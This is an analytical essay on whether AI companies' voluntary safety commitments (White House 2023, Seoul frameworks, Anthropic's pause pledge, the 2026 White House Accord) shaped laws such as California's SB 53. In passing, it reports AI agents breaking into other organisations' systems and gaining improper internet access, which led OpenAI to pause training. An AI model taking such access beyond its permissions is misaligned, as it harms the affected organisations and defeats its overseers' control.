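In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company got one point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

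The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy instead of broken promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the promise to protect weights had little relevance to them. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the public could not tell whether a company that disclosed little was keeping its promises.

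The high scores have the opposite problem. They measure compliance but not depth, since a company can score well by doing what it would have done anyway. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they have done about each commitment, partly to show whether they changed their conduct.

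The Seoul promise was easier to check because it had a deadline. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, although xAI's was a draft. Lily Stelling and three colleagues later graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks gave a number for acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which the company would stop development.

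People have also used the Seoul commitments to criticise a company, as defenders of norm-building would hope. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The exchange drew public attention to the delay, but the parliamentarians had no means of penalising Google.

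### From company frameworks to law

California's first frontier AI bill was stronger than the law it eventually passed. In 2024, its legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. He did not base the veto on the companies' voluntary commitments.

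A year later, he signed SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The required contents closely resemble the Seoul commitments and include thresholds for catastrophic risk, measures to reduce it, the use of outside assessors, and internal governance. Developers must also describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, the subject on which the White House signatories had disclosed least.

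| Measure | Carried over from voluntary frameworks | Added | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Published framework with risk thresholds | Incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Framework with risk thresholds and outside evaluation | Reports on models and incidents to EU officials | Signing is voluntary, but breaking the underlying law can bring fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
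| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. It requires a developer to explain how it will deal with a catastrophic risk, but does not forbid it to release a model whose risks exceed its own thresholds. The EU code keeps a version of that promise. Signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they choose most of the criteria themselves.

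A company can also rewrite its framework to promise less, without anyone's permission. SB 53 requires the company to follow its current framework, publish any new version within 30 days, and justify important changes.

This is the kind of progress DeSombre described. SB 53 came only sixteen months after the Seoul commitments, about half the time governments took to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Companies had shown that they could write safety frameworks, which made it hard to argue that a law requiring them was unworkable. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It also hoped that a law would stop competition from eroding those practices.

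That endorsement also suggests the law had little depth for companies that already complied. It had more for companies that lagged behind, and for those that might have stopped reporting once it became inconvenient. The voluntary frameworks clearly influenced the law's contents, but they explain less well why California passed a law at all. California was already trying to regulate, since Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit.

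Later state laws have gone further. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California created a process for validating AI auditors in the autumn of 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm attributes the wave of state legislation partly to more powerful models and to the year's security breaches, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The companies' earlier promises are therefore only part of the reason for these laws.

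### Anthropic's pause pledge

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or withhold a model if the model became too dangerous for the safeguards the company had ready. Anthropic dropped this promise, the best-known of its kind, when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It promises instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

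Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less willing to regulate, and one company probably could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

An example shows why that argument has some force. Suppose three equally advanced companies each add 3 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of 9. If one pauses, and the other two take over its customers, build faster and add 4 points each, the total falls only to 8 and the company that paused loses its business. If all three pause, the total falls to zero. A company that wants this result has a reason to offer to pause if the others join, much as players in the Munich experiment promised more when their offers bound everyone.

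But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, so competition in 2026 was no surprise, and a promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons not to. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology. He welcomed the fuller reporting but worried that, without a fixed point at which to stop, danger could increase gradually without ever causing alarm.

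Other companies had allowed themselves similar exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company may lower its standards to match the least careful one, their promises offer the least protection when competition is strongest.

This episode supports part of Gardiner's case, because the public could take comfort for more than two years in a promise that Anthropic later found too burdensome. It is weaker evidence that the promise delayed a law. During those years Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and no one has identified a legislature that held back because Anthropic had promised to pause.

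Companies have also stopped work without such a pledge. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after agents gained improper access to the internet, and then cancelled the release of one (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026, *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*). However, OpenAI acted after discovering failures, while Anthropic's original pledge was meant to stop work before one occurred.

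### Voluntary promises in the fight over legislation

The clearest evidence that companies have used voluntary arrangements to oppose laws comes from the dispute over whether Congress should override state AI rules. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the Trump administration that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. It complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

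In a related request that August, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to have California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both are voluntary, although the EU code is backed by a binding law. Newsom still signed SB 53 the following month.

The campaign to override state AI laws had other motives. Its supporters in Congress argued mostly that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and help China. Those arguments and the one from voluntary cooperation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

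Industry pressure has also weakened a voluntary measure. In June 2026, Trump ordered a scheme under which developers could let the government examine powerful models before release. PPC Land (2026) reported that a draft had allowed 90 days for the examination, but the final order allowed 30, after the industry and Trump's former adviser David Sacks objected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the result an important step, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions".

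By September, some companies were asking for more than voluntary measures. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the industry had to slow down until safeguards caught up. He wanted the government to require transparency and outside audits, and to make permanent a system of *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside a company. Anthropic promised to let such evaluators in without waiting for a law, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

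These requests are evidence against a simple version of the critics' argument, that companies make promises only to avoid laws. But a national law could replace stricter state laws, so OpenAI's support for federal rules doesn't by itself show that it wanted stronger rules overall. The September promise to admit evaluators, like a government's agreement to inspections, is more informative than most promises, but the companies would still have to give the evaluators wide access and let them publish their findings.

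### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology leaders signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

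The accord sets out four layers of control for each company that trains or deploys frontier models:

- internal controls to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

The White House's AI safety accord contains no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. The government will not appoint the auditor, and there is no common testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

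In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government objects to the pact's wording because the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and no one can prove that a company has broken a belief. The official says the only firm promise is to meet regularly on standards. The official overlooks a later sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026): "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Still, nobody defined how good the controls had to be.

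The accord is shorter and less detailed than the 2023 commitments and drops public reporting, but it adds outside audits and board oversight. It requires less than Anthropic and OpenAI had just offered, and it includes neither embedded evaluators nor a slower pace of development. Those two companies had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta opposed one. All four signed, so signing is weak evidence that a company would accept costly limits.

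Zuckerberg told reporters that the voluntary AI safety accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Pichai called it historic. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that it let companies decide what safety means, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, summarised it as an agreement not to be regulated.

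The text leaves more room for regulation than Marcus's summary suggests. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, which has many of the same elements, including independent evaluation. The accord could help the bill by showing that six large companies accept the principle, much as the Seoul frameworks helped SB 53.

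The accord could also give opponents of regulation a reason to wait. While some members of Congress proposed mandatory safeguards, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, called for voluntary commitments instead, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Malhotra and colleagues' surveys would lead us to expect this substitution. But in an interview the day before the signing, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, Johnson had said that Congress should not "hyper-regulate" AI, and Trump had opposed new rules for months. The accord therefore did not create their opposition, though it gave them both an alternative to point to.

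### From signature to deadlines

The accord's first specific dates came on 3 December 2026, when officials from Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The White House statement, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), gives these deadlines:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
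| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Semafor reported that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The deadlines do make failure easier to see, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't, whereas nobody could have said in October whether its controls were "robust". They also came only nine weeks after the companies signed, while the White House never built any monitoring into the 2023 commitments. But by early December none of the dates had passed, and all of them concern setting up a process, so a company could meet every one and still release a dangerous model.

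A more definite promise may also have more legal force than Trump's description suggests. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, which may include a firm that breaks a public promise to provide a specific safeguard. Such a case would be harder to win if the promise were vague. The commission is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force.

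Competition law also complicates voluntary agreements between AI companies. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' regular meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Companies that agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law even if their motive is safety. A joint pause, which would do far more than a pause by one company, may therefore require legislation or at least explicit government permission.

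The task force has until about the start of February 2027 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. By then, all the accord's first deadlines will have passed. If the signatories have hired auditors, they will have shown that they can organise an audit. If they also back a bill that makes the audits compulsory and the results public, without asking Congress to override stronger state laws in exchange, that will be much better evidence that the accord was a first step.
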